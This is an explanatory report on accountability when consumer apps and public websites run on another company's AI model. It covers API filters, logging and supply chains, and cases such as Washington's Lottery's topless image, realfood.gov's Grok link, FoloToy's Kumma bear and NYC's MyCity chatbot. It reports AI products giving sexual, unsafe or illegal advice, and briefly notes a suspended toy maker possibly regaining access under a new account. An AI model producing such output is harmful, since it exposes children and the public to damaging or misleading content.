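# Who answers for harmful outputs when a consumer app runs on another company's AI model

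## How does an app built on another company's model work, and who controls each part?

Companies and public bodies that offer the public an AI feature often do not own the AI model behind it. An AI model is a program trained on very large collections of text or images to produce new text or images on request. Few organisations have the money, computing power and staff to train a leading model, so a handful of companies do it and sell access to the rest. A model provider is a company that trains a model and offers it to other businesses. The best known are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The app owner is the company or public body that offers the product to the public under its own name. Often an integrator, such as an advertising agency, software vendor or reseller, connects the model to the app owner's product. The result is a wrapper app, which gets its main function from another company's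 model and adds its own name, design and instructions.

Lotteries, toy makers, advertisers and government departments have launched products that run on other companies' models, and some of these products have given users sexual or dangerous output that nobody intended. Working out who should answer for that output starts with identifying which company controlled each part of the product.

### One request, from selfie to finished picture

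Suppose a state lottery runs a promotion, similar to one from Washington's Lottery, in which visitors upload a selfie and get a picture of themselves on a dream holiday. The lottery is the app owner. It hires an advertising agency, the integrator, to build the site, and the agency buys access to an image model from a cloud company that resells it.

The visitor picks the photo, and the agency and the lottery decide what else the visitor can do. An open text box accepts anything the visitor types, so it leaves much more room for trouble than a menu of six destinations. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for firms that build on its models, recommends narrowing the range of inputs for this reason. At this point the photo is on the agency's server, and the reseller and the model provider have received nothing yet. The agency can see the photo and can keep it for as long as the law and its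 agreement with the lottery allow.

Next the app adds its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it attaches to every request and that the user normally does not see. Here the instructions might be to keep the face recognisable, the clothes on and the mood suitable for families. The agency usually writes them. The lottery can ask to read them and have them changed, but the technology does not force the agency to show them. The app then sends the photo, the instructions and the visitor's choice through an API, the paid connection that carries requests to a model and returns its output. The full request passes through the reseller's and the provider's systems, so their automated checks can cover the system prompt and their logs may include it.

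Before the request reaches the model, it passes through a safety filter, a separate program that blocks requests or outputs it classifies as harmful. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide states that the company filters all prompts and generated images, and it gives the customer two levels of strictness. The default, "auto", seeks to limit some kinds of age-inappropriate content, and "low" filters less. So the provider builds and runs the filter, the agency sets its strictness with one word of code, and the lottery may not know there was a choice. App owners and integrators can also run their own filters. Futurism reported that FoloToy, the Singapore maker of a talking teddy bear called Kumma, told the American consumer group PIRG that it did not use OpenAI's filters and had developed its own moderation system.

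Then the model generates the picture. Only the provider can change how the model works. The agency picks a model from the provider's list, but it cannot inspect that model or keep using it after the provider retires it. OpenAI retired its DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 image models on 12 May 2026 and shut down another, gpt-image-1, on 23 October. Any promotion still running on one of them had to switch to a different model or stop, no matter how much testing its owner had done on the old one.

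A second filter checks the finished picture. If it blocks the picture, OpenAI returns an error that can show whether the block came at the input or the output stage and give a broad category such as "sexual" or "violence". The error doesn't include the filter's internal scores. OpenAI advises developers to keep these details for their own logs and show the visitor a generic message. The agency can therefore know that its promotion keeps producing blocked pictures without the lottery or the public knowing. According to *GPT Image 2*, documentation from the small reseller EmpirioLabs, the customer pays even for an explicit picture that the filter withholds, because the check runs after generation. An explicit picture that the filter misses comes back to the app as an ordinary success, with no warning.

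The app shows the visitor whatever picture it receives, unless the agency has added a check at this last step. OpenAI recommends that a person review outputs before use wherever possible, but that is hardly practical for an instant promotion open to thousands of people. Once the picture appears, the visitor may take a screenshot.

That screenshot can matter a lot because the other records are patchy. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of image requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. When a cloud company resells the model, the reseller may hold the logs. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Vikram Singh (2025) told a customer on behalf of Microsoft that its Azure service stored prompts and outputs from OpenAI's models for up to 30 days and that OpenAI had no access to them.

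Some customers can arrange for the provider to keep no log of their content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that for approved customers, the company retains neither prompts nor outputs after processing, and its staff cannot review them. A newer version, which OpenAI was testing with early customers in August 2026, lets automated systems search for patterns across many requests, but staff receive only the type and severity of an alert. OpenAI does keep images that a scan flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review. In return for the privacy, OpenAI makes these customers responsible for making sure their users follow its policies. If a visitor complains to the lottery six weeks after the event, the only surviving copies may be the screenshot and whatever the agency chose to store.

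### The same promotion on an open-weight model or a plain link

The agency could have avoided the API by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Anyone can download the files of such a model and run it without the provider's servers or supervision. The agency would then choose which version to use, keep it for years if it wanted, and decide whether to put safety filters around it. It would also hold all the logs. The company that trained the model would see none of the requests and would have no account to suspend.

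That transfers a lot of control to what may be the smallest firm in the chain. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that an auditor can examine a model whose files are open, but the software around it can stay as opaque as before. In their example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component fetches the employee's recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, and an open-weight model writes a reply to match. A moment of stress ends up as a formal report. Studying the model's files would not reveal the cause, because the error occurred in a different component. A lottery that bought its promotion from an agency is still in much the same position, since it sees only the finished product.

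An even simpler arrangement is a plain link, where an organisation puts a button on its website that sends visitors to another company's chatbot, as the US government nutrition site realfood.gov did. Visitors are then using the chatbot company's product under that company's rules. The website's owner can choose which chatbot to link to, word the invitation and remove the button. It does not control the system prompt, the filters or the settings for keeping or deleting conversations, and it gets no record of what the chatbot told its visitors. In its business chat products, for example, OpenAI gives control of those conversation settings to each user or to the administrators of the customer's workspace, and a website owner that only links to a chatbot is neither.

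| | Model called through an API | Open-weight model run by the integrator | Plain link to another company's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Integrator, from what the provider currently offers | Integrator, which can keep an old version | Chatbot company |
| System prompt | Integrator or app owner | Integrator or app owner | Chatbot company |
| Safety filters | Provider, with some settings left to the integrator; others can add their own | Integrator, if it installs any | Chatbot company |
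| Sight of requests and outputs | Integrator; provider or reseller within its logging rules | Integrator | Chatbot company |
| Power to stop it | Provider, reseller, integrator or app owner | Integrator or app owner | Website owner can only remove the link |

The website owner in the last column has the least control, yet visitors come to the chatbot because of the owner's name. They may not notice or care that they have moved from one company's product to another's.

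### Why the companies in a chain may not know each other

Neumann and Singh observe that each party in such a chain can generally see and control only the components it manages. This limits both the model provider's view and control of the app and the app developer's view and control of the model.

The lottery can see the agency and perhaps no other company in the chain. The agency may have subcontracted the technical work, and the subcontractor may have bought access to the model through a reseller. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge fails to pass between companies in such a chain. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less skilled, although they work closest to where the harm occurs. Businesses at the end of the chain know their own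 use best but may never hear of weaknesses that other companies found earlier. Commercial confidentiality explains part of this. In other cases, the firm that created a risk does not know it has done so, or the risk appears only when two firms' technologies are combined. The paper is about AI that acts on its own in regulated industries, but a holiday-picture promotion has the same gaps.

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical medical case in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. A company updates its software for transcribing doctors' speech, which improves accuracy overall but causes more errors on a few medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The transcripts go into patients' records, which a second company's program reads to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The warnings get worse, and several hospitals stop using the program.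 The second company may not know that the first exists, let alone that it updated its software. Hopkins and colleagues call this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each firm can plausibly blame another and the injured person is sent from one support desk to the next.

The model provider may know just as little about who is further down the chain. For some products and models, OpenAI asks who the customer is, and its *API Organization Verification* page lists a legal name, an address and a tax identifier among the details it may request. Even then, the name would be the account holder's, which in the lottery's case is the agency or the reseller. When PIRG tried signing up with several providers in March 2026, most wanted little more than an email address and a payment card, according to Futurism.

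The model company can see even less about the people using the app. App builders can attach a safety identifier to each request, a scrambled code that represents one user without revealing who they are. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells app builders to tie every upload to a user and explains how to send the code with image requests. The code lets OpenAI block one abusive user without cutting off the rest of the app. But OpenAI recommends these identifiers and does not require them, and without them one user's misuse appears to come from the app as a whole.

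Gateways, which connect an app to several providers' models, add another layer between the app and the providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how its gateway passes the user codes on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenRouter, another gateway, relays a provider's decision to block a request and can also bar an account from using a particular model.

The Ars Technica report *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* covered toys that appeared to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI responded that it had no direct relationship with one of the toy makers, Alilo, and saw no traffic from its domain. That response is equally consistent with Alilo's toy reaching the model through another company's account and with the toy not using OpenAI's model at all.

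OpenAI suspended FoloToy in November 2025 after PIRG reported that the company's Kumma bear had talked about sexual matters and given children unsafe advice, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Futurism reported that the bear was back on sale less than two weeks later with OpenAI's newest models. FoloToy later advertised access to GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Futurism raised two possibilities: FoloToy was lying about the model, or it had opened a new account under a different name. A provider that identifies customers by account would struggle to detect such a new account.

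Outsiders are no better at tracing these links. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to identify links among about 9,700 organisations. They warn that public documents omit private deals and that the map's coverage is best around the large model providers. Such a map would probably miss an agency's subcontract for a short promotion.

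### Four meanings of "answering for" an output

A company can answer for a harmful output in four ways. It can fix the problem by stopping the output and changing the product so that it does not happen again. It can tell the public truthfully what happened. It can pay compensation, refunds or legal costs. Or it can be punished, for example with a fine from a regulator or the loss of its account with the model provider, whether or not the injured person gains anything.

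Hopkins and colleagues divide responses to harm slightly differently, into recourse (halting a harm), repair (restoring the injured party to its earlier state), reparation (compensating for the harm) and prevention. Fixing covers recourse, prevention and the technical side of repair, and paying corresponds roughly to reparation. They leave recognition of a harm off the list because they treat it as a precondition of any remedy, and they leave out punishment because their subject is what the injured party gets. This report includes both because OpenAI's visible response to the Kumma findings consisted of a public statement and a suspension.

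The lottery, the agency and the model provider can each fix different things. The lottery can take its promotion offline within minutes but cannot retrain the model. The agency can rewrite the system prompt or tighten the filter. The provider can change the model, but that would affect many other customers, and it may not prioritize one lottery's bad picture. Hopkins and colleagues write that a remedy has to be achievable, and that the parties needed for it have to agree or feel compelled to act.

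Journalists will call the lottery first because its name is on the page, but the lottery may have less information than anyone else involved. To explain truthfully what happened, it may need the agency's logs and the provider's account of why its filter let the picture through.

A company can have to pay for a fault it could not have fixed. In Fast Company's *The dangers of AI-powered toys* (2025), the consumer law scholar Christine Riefa expects the toy manufacturer to be liable, because the AI is part of its product and the AI company's contracts probably protect the AI company from liability. Yet the manufacturer "may have very little control" over the model, and Riefa says the actual risk comes entirely from how the model behaves.

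A model provider can penalize an app maker long before anyone settles who should compensate users or fix the product. OpenAI cut off FoloToy within days of PIRG's findings, but the suspension didn't compensate any families. FoloToy still had to fix the bear, and its own safety audit took less than two weeks.

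## What happened when marketers and public bodies launched such apps?

In each of five well-documented cases from 2024 to 2026, the first public report of a fault came from a user, a journalist or the person in the picture, not from the organisation whose name was on the product. The cases differ in how much the organisation then disclosed and in whether outsiders could tell which company had made the model.

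### Washington's Lottery, March and April 2024

Washington's Lottery opened a mobile site called "Test Drive a Win" in early March 2024. The site was part of a campaign by the advertising agency VML Seattle, according to PetaPixel's *Washington’s Lottery Shuts Down AI App After It Generated Topless Photo*, which cites the trade magazine Ad Age. Visitors threw a virtual dart at a board of dream holidays, then uploaded or took a photo of their face. The site placed the face in the holiday the dart had hit.

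On 30 March a 50-year-old woman from Tumwater, who gave only her first name, Megan, hit "swim with the sharks". She described the result to Jason Rantz, a conservative radio host at Seattle's KTTH, and gave his show the picture. Rantz (2024), in *Washington’s Lottery forced to pull site after creating AI porn*, described a smiling version of Megan sitting on a bed in what looked like a bedroom inside an aquarium. She wore a swimsuit bottom and no top, and the lottery's logo was in the corner.

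PetaPixel wrote that Megan had asked the site for a picture of herself swimming with sharks, but in Rantz's account the dart determined the scene and she supplied only her face. If he is right, she typed nothing that could have prompted the nudity. Users of the portrait app Lensa had complained of similar results after uploading ordinary selfies. The picture also got the scene wrong, since Megan was not swimming and Gizmodo described the fish around her as giant goldfish.

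Her complaint reached the lottery by an odd route. She told a friend, who happened to know someone who worked there.

Over the following days, the lottery told Rantz that before launch it had agreed to a comprehensive set of rules for the images, including that people in them be fully clothed. It told Ars Technica that it had worked with "the developers of the AI platform" to set "strict parameters" (*After AI-generated porn report, Washington Lottery pulls down interactive web app*, 2024). A spokesperson said the site had produced thousands of images that all fell within the guidelines, but that "one purported user is too many".

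According to a statement sent to Rantz on the evening of Tuesday 2 April, the lottery had heard about the picture earlier that week and had the developers check all the parameters. They "were comfortable with the settings", and the site stayed up. The lottery took it offline about three hours after Rantz's show asked about the picture. It attributed the decision to further internal discussions that day, but did not explain to Rantz why it had waited until after his inquiry. *Washington State's Lottery*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, describes an "immediate shutdown", although the lottery had left the site up after first hearing about the picture.

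The developers' check probably could not have revealed much, because looking at the settings would show only whether the rule about clothing was still in place. If Megan's picture is genuine, the system produced it with the rule in place, and it would have been more useful to find out how often that happened. Rantz said on air that he had expected the lottery to tighten the instructions and carry on. Ars Technica responded that the fix might not be so simple, because researchers had found that well-known image models, despite their filters, still produced unsafe pictures in a significant minority of tests with problematic prompts.

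The claim about thousands of acceptable images is also weaker than it sounds. The lottery told Rantz that it had not seen the picture Megan reported. If someone had checked every image the site generated, they should have found hers or been able to say it was not there. The lottery did not explain how it knew that the rest complied. It may have relied only on the lack of other complaints, but a visitor who got an embarrassing picture might well have closed the page without reporting it.

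Even if the lottery was right about the rest, a fault this rare is hard to find before launch. If the site produced one such picture in every 3,000, a team that generated 100 trial pictures would have had about a 3% chance of seeing one.

The lottery named neither the agency nor the model in its press statements. Ars Technica asked which AI models or outside vendors were involved and what specific safeguards they had built, but the spokesperson did not answer those questions. Trade press coverage of the launch named VML as the agency, but the maker of the image model is not known. The AI Incident Database lists the lottery as both developer and deployer, which suggests that it built its own image generator, although the lottery spoke of separate developers.

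Rantz wrote that his show could not authenticate the picture, and the lottery consistently called it "purported". Gizmodo reported that the lottery did not confirm whether the report it had received was the one about Megan. The picture may therefore not have come from the site, or someone may have altered it afterwards, though nobody involved has said so. The logo in the corner is weak evidence of its origin, because anyone with editing software could add one. The site's records could have resolved this, if the agency or its supplier had kept them.

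The site was still down on Thursday 4 April, when visitors saw an apology and a notice that the app was unavailable. The lottery confirmed to Fox News that it had shut the site because of the report. Megan said she was pleased and that whoever was responsible should be fired. The lottery told the public that something might have gone wrong, but it did not identify a cause and may not have known it.

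### realfood.gov, February 2026

The Trump administration's website for its new dietary guidelines, realfood.gov, had a far larger audience. Mike Tyson promoted it in a Super Bowl ad paid for by the nonprofit MAHA Center. The National Design Studio, a government team led by Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia, built the site, as Natalie Alms reported in Government Executive's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026). Over the weekend of the game, the site added a box for visitors' questions under the words "Use Grok to get real answers about real food." Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

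The box was in effect a link to grok.com, where visitors could ask a few questions before they had to sign up. At busy times Grok turned visitors away and offered them priority if they created an account. It had a free plan and paid plans of up to $300 a month. xAI trained its models on conversations unless the user opted out or used a private mode, and only account holders could do either. A parent without an account who came from a government page to ask about a child's diet therefore had less control over how xAI used the conversation than a registered user did.

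Kyle Diamantas, head of the Food and Drug Administration's Human Foods Program, announced the government's new nutrition tool as an "AI integration" that would give parents and consumers clear and concise answers, according to STAT News' *We tested the government's official new AI nutrition tool*.

Reporters soon got answers that a health department would not publish. 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* found that Grok would recommend foods for that purpose and discuss which part of the human body was the most nutritious to eat. Landymore's *US Government Deploys Elon Musk’s Grok as Nutrition Bot*, a fuller account of the tests, reports that Grok also played along with a reader's joke on the same sexual theme and added practical instructions. The testers needed no technical tricks to get these answers.

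They had, however, been trying to get problematic answers, as Landymore acknowledges, whereas the lottery user said she wanted a holiday picture. Someone planning dinner was unlikely to see the sexual answers. An adult who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a risky sexual practice may be better off with safety advice than with a refusal. The answers were a problem mainly because a health department had introduced the chatbot as a help with meals and shopping, for parents among others, and had apparently done nothing to limit it to that purpose.

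Wired tested something closer to ordinary use. Mullin (2026), in *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees*, reported that some of Grok's answers contradicted the government's new guidelines, which put protein first and give new emphasis to red meat. Landymore reports that Grok recommended the traditional daily amount of protein, 0.8 grams per kilogram of body weight, and told users to limit red and processed meat. Many nutritionists would prefer Grok's advice, but the department had put the chatbot on the page explaining its policy without making sure the answers would match that policy.

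Alyssa Moran, a nutrition policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told STAT News that AI held promise for cheap, convenient and tailored advice. She also said that such models tend to repeat stereotypes about eating and weight and need much more testing before widespread public use, and "certainly" before a government promotes them.

Alms's publication sent the administration questions on Monday 9 February. The wording on the page then changed from "Use Grok" to "Use AI", but the box still led to grok.com. A White House official replied that people were welcome to use any AI model they chose and that this was the publicly available version of Grok, "which is also an approved government tool".

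The General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, did clear Grok for official use by every agency in September 2025, according to Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business* (2025). Agencies could buy it for 42 cents each until March 2027. But Government Executive noted that most of the government's earlier uses were internal. The health department, for instance, used Grok to schedule and manage its social media posts. An employee who drafts a post with Grok can discard a bad draft, but visitors to realfood.gov got answers directly from xAI's consumer product. Approval for internal use is therefore weak evidence that Grok was suitable for answering the public.

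The White House, the health department and the Agriculture Department did not answer Alms's more specific questions about whether a government contract covered the link, why they had chosen Grok and what guardrails would keep its answers accurate. xAI did not respond either. Unlike in the lottery case, the public knew which companies and offices were involved, but it did not learn whether any of them had accepted responsibility for the answers.

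The choice of chatbot was also contentious because Grok had generated millions of sexualised images of women and children in late December 2025. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it, and the British media regulator and the state of California opened investigations. xAI announced new safety measures in mid-January, but journalists then found loopholes in them. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "reckless" to keep steering the public to Grok and wanted all federal use paused until an independent party had found it safe. Donald Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, objected that the link used public trust in the government to win users for Musk.

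The department could have foreseen some trouble without knowing much about AI, since Grok's recent record was in the news. As far as outsiders can tell, the lottery had no comparable warning. The department could also have told visitors that they were leaving a government site for a commercial chatbot. Its known response to the questions was to remove the supplier's name from the page, which left visitors with less information.

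### Three cases in which the supplier was known

The lottery chose not to name its suppliers. In three other cases, the public knew within days which technology company was involved, but the outcomes still varied considerably.

In January 2024, the Australian television broadcaster Nine News showed an altered photograph of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian state parliament, with her breasts enlarged and her midriff exposed. Purcell posted it next to the original. Nine's news director in Melbourne apologised and said that automation in Photoshop, Adobe's editing program, had produced something inconsistent with the original while the graphics department was resizing the picture. Adobe replied that such changes would have required "human intervention and approval". Nine's staff were using a supplier's tool directly, with no consumer app or agency involved.

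Nine's and Adobe's explanations are largely compatible. Photoshop can generate new parts of a picture when someone extends its edges, so it may have generated the clothing and the body. A person would still have had to start that process, accept the result and send it to air. Adobe's explanation concerned those steps, where an employee could have stopped the change that Nine described. Nine's apology was better justified than its explanation, because a broadcaster chooses what it puts on screen, even when software generated the image.

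New York City launched its MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services, in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was telling businesses they could do illegal things, such as taking a share of their workers' tips. The danger was legal and financial rather than sexual, similar to that of the wrong refund advice from Air Canada's chatbot. The city kept the chatbot running. Mayor Eric Adams agreed that it was "wrong in some areas", as Ars Technica quoted him a week later, but argued that technology has to be used in the real environment for its problems to be fixed.

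The city kept the chatbot online, with warnings that its answers could be wrong. That left shopkeepers to check the answers, though they had come to the site because they did not know the rules. In January 2026, nearly two years after The Markup's report, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would scrap the chatbot, and presented the decision as a way to save money in a tight budget. It was public knowledge throughout that Microsoft supplied the technology, but this did little to speed up the decision. Washington's Lottery, which did not name its supplier, took its site down within days of one complaint.

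Epic Games was the quickest to repair a product and keep it running. In May 2025 it put a talking Darth Vader into Fortnite, its online game. Google's Gemini model generated the character's lines, and the voice company ElevenLabs reproduced the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones, with his family's agreement. Epic named both suppliers at launch. Players soon got Vader to swear and repeat a slur, and recordings spread online. Epic said it had released a fix within 30 minutes of the incident.

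The half-hour figure comes from Epic, which did not describe the fix in detail. The speed is plausible because Epic makes the game, employs the engineers who connected the model to it and can update it for every player at once. It did not have to call an agency or wait for Google to change Gemini. Players were also publishing recordings of what Vader said, a much faster warning than the lottery's, which came through a friend who knew someone there. A game company could defend keeping the character because it could block the fault and check for it, whereas the lottery's developers had already looked at their settings and found nothing to change.

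In these five cases, the speed of the response seems to have depended more on who controlled the product and how much its owner wanted to keep it than on whether the public knew the supplier's name. But the sample is small and skewed towards cases that journalists chose to cover, so it cannot show how often a supplier stays unknown.

### How often incident records identify the supplier

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gathered a much larger collection of 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. The study's main purpose was to find out whether companies listed on American stock markets had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI later caused. The researchers could make that comparison only for the 1,901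 incidents in which a company involved had filed reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the event.

The study's coding scheme separates three roles that incident databases often combine. A *deployer* used the AI system under its own authority. A *provider* developed the system and put it on the market or into service under its own name. An *upstream provider* supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. These terms follow the European Union's AI Act and can mislead, because the company that this report calls the model provider would usually be the upstream provider in a wrapper app, and the app owner may be both deployer and provider.

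Two language models from Anthropic coded the incidents from the incident records and the full text of the news articles behind them. One coded every incident, and the other independently coded a tenth of them. For each role, the model marked the party as named, described (such as "a US regional bank") or unknown. It had to support each label with an exact quotation and could not fill gaps from general knowledge. The main model agreed closely with a human coder on 100 incidents, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between the two models ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 on who the provider was and from 0.66 to 0.84 on the deployer. The paper gives no separate figure for the upstream provider, which is probably the hardest of the three to determine.

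The published results also don't give an overall rate for how often the coders could name the upstream provider, though the labels are in the released dataset. The nearest figure comes from a side check in which Allmendinger and colleagues also counted upstream providers as responsible companies. This added 53 incidents to the 1,901, mostly through Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and the chip company NVIDIA.

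The figure of 53 leaves out some incidents with a known supplier, because the check could add an incident only if the supplier filed with the SEC and the incident was not already in the sample. The study's sample of SEC registrants did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which supply models to many apps. By the researchers' count, OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

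MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, an undated set of charts covering incidents since 2015, reports that the developer of the AI system is unknown in almost half of them. The true share is probably higher for apps built on another company's model, because the AI Incident Database, which the tracker draws on, can count an app's owner as the developer, as it did with Washington's Lottery.

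The coding rules used by Allmendinger and colleagues would avoid that error, because they require coders to work from the articles and disregard the databases' own developer and deployer fields. But coders cannot recover a name that no article contains. From the coverage of the lottery, they would presumably code the deployer as "named" and the supplier of the image model as "unknown". When an app owner declines to answer a reporter, the missing information is also absent from the databases and from any research that uses them.

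Companies involved reported the event in their filings in only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Those that only deployed someone else's system had also given the least warning, having disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that provided the system. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss risks specific to AI, such as a provider changing the system without telling them.

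One of the study's worked examples is My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology that Snap added to its messaging app Snapchat in 2023. That August, My AI posted an unintelligible image to users' feeds, which Snap blamed on a software glitch. The study's summary of the case lists Snap as both deployer and provider and has no entry for the model's supplier. Snap had not mentioned any harm from AI in its February 2023 annual report. In October, in its first quarterly report after the incident, it warned that its AI products might fail to perform or produce harmful output, and that this could damage its reputation and user engagement.

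Snap had added safeguards to My AI that spring. Allmendinger and colleagues cite this among several cases in which a company changed its product after an incident, and they attribute those changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than to disclosure. The disclosure rules do not apply to most app owners of the kind discussed here. State lotteries and federal health departments, for example, do not file risk reports for investors. In 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents, no deployer or provider was a company registered with the SEC.

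## Why can an innocent request produce sexual or harmful output?

A user who asks for a holiday picture of herself supplies a face and perhaps a place, and the model generates the body, clothes and pose. A child who asks a toy a question likewise does not specify how frank the answer should be. The model fills these gaps with whatever was typical of its training material. Whether the result reaches the user then depends on the filters, instructions and choices of the companies that built the app.

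*Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models* (Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) defines harm amplification as occurring when a picture's harm score exceeds its prompt's by more than a set margin, which each product's owner has to choose. In one of the paper's examples, a request for a person venting frustration produced a picture spattered with blood. The researchers, all at Google, also analysed 1,125 pairs of prompts and pictures that five or six trained raters had labelled. Pictures of women were more sexual than their prompts significantly more often than pictures of men were, but there was no significant difference for violence. The pairs came from a public contest to find failures in image models, so they don't measure how often ordinary users encounter such failures.

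### What image models learn about women's bodies

Developers train an image model on huge numbers of captioned pictures, and the model learns which visual features tend to go with which words. If pictures captioned "woman" often show bare skin, the model will tend to add bare skin when a prompt asks for a woman and doesn't mention clothes.

The portrait app Lensa made this problem widely known in 2022. Its users uploaded 10 to 20 photos, chose a gender and paid for a batch of stylised portraits. An Asian woman reporting for MIT Technology Review (2022) received 100 portraits, of which 16 were topless and another 14 showed her in skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. Her colleagues' portraits included astronauts and album covers. When she told the app she was male, it gave her clothed portraits in which she could recognise herself, probably because it then sent the model different prompts.

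Lensa ran on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model trained on LAION-5B, a collection of images and captions scraped from the web. Sexual material was common in that collection. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms. *Avatars Gone Wild*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that Lensa's terms of service disallowed nudes. Those terms bind users but don't affect what the model draws.

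Prisma Labs, the company behind Lensa, said that all genders faced "sporadic sexualization". Prisma chose the model and controlled the prompts, so it could have done more about this than an app owner that hires an agency could. It could also have checked the portraits before delivering them. The developers of Stable Diffusion could have removed more sexual images before training.

Developers have done more of that cleaning for later models, with limited success. Doh and colleagues generated 13,200 pictures each with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the newer 3.5 Medium, whose developers had used software to screen out sexual training images. Every prompt asked for a front photo of a man or woman of a stated race, usually with an adjective such as "happy" or "intelligent". In both versions, women appeared with more of the neck, shoulders and upper chest exposed than men, whatever the adjective. Software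 for detecting sexual images also flagged the women more often. This evidence is weaker because, as the researchers acknowledge, such software tends to rate pictures of women as more sexual than they are.

For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) recruited 60 women and non-binary people aged 18 to 35 and living in Britain. They rated 1,200 AI-generated pictures of men, women and non-binary people on a six-point scale from safe for work to sexualised or nude. Three people rated each picture, and 22% of the ratings fell in the more sexualised half of the scale. The prompts described ordinary features such as hair or eyes, and none was meant to produce sexual images. Half the pictures came from longer descriptions written by language models, which the researchers had told to set aside their usual caution. These pictures did not score significantly differently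 from the rest.

F-Lite, one of the two image models in the study, was trained only on pictures labelled safe for work, but it did no better than the other, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Cleaning the training data may therefore not be enough, although the labels on F-Lite's 80 million training pictures may have been poor.

In the study, neutral descriptions of women received lower ratings than several other categories, including flattering descriptions of men. Unflattering descriptions such as "frizzy hair" raised ratings for every gender. An app owner that tests only with attractive models and plain prompts could miss the problem. But the researchers asked for full-length photos and focused on physical features, so the 22% figure is not an estimate for a selfie promotion.

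### Inventing a body below the face

An uploaded photo creates another difficulty when it shows only part of a person. The best-known example is the altered picture of the Australian politician Georgie Purcell. Thomson (2024) explains in *Nine was slammed for 'AI editing' a Victorian MP's dress* that Photoshop's "expand" tool, which fills new space at a picture's edges, needs no text prompt. The tool continues Purcell's dress if the photo reaches her hips, but Thomson notes that it has to make up much more, and its results vary more, if the photo stops at her neck or the middle of her torso.

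TV Tonight's *Were AI tools to blame in Nine photo error after all?* (2024) reports that Cam Wilson of the Australian news site Crikey used Photoshop to extend cropped photos of six politicians. Photoshop always put the three men in suits. It gave each of the three women a more revealing lower half, in some cases with briefs or a short dress, and only one of the women's photos came back with trousers.

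This was a small, informal test of one tool. The men also wore suits in the original photos, and a jacket and tie make the missing trousers easy to predict, while a blouse could go with almost anything. That may explain some of the difference, but it hardly explains why the software so often generated revealing clothing for a politician in a professional portrait.

The same thing happened to Elizabeth Laraki, a product designer who had worked at Google, before a conference in 2024. NDTV's *Unbuttoned Blouse, Made-Up Bra* (2024) reported her complaint that an advertisement showed her with an open blouse and a hint of underwear. According to the AI Incident Database, a designer had cropped her portrait to a square for the conference website. Whoever ran the social media accounts did not have the original and used the square version in the advertisement. The designer then used an AI tool to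 make the image taller, though nobody had asked for a different blouse. The organisers apologised.

Nine and the conference could have prevented these errors by using the original photo or comparing the result with it. A selfie promotion has no such original, because the visitor never supplied a picture of her body, and no employee sees the result before she does. The Washington's Lottery picture, if genuine, may have arisen in this way. The integrator can prevent the problem by placing each face on a ready-made, clothed figure that the app owner has approved, though visitors would get less varied pictures. The company that makes the image tool could also train it to continue the clothing it can see and to choose modest clothing when it sees none.

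### What filters miss

A filter should stop anything unsuitable that the model generates. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three image checkers with the agreed judgement of two people on 400 generated pictures. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker matched that judgement on 59.0% of the pictures, Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and Moderation API on 89.2%.

A filter with even the best of these figures could still miss many harmful pictures. If nine pictures in ten are harmless, a filter that blocks nothing is right 90% of the time. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested moderation systems on pictures that people had labelled. The systems were usually right when they flagged a picture, but they missed a substantial share of the harmful ones. The pictures came from deliberately harmful prompts, so the result may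 differ for harmful pictures produced by innocent prompts.

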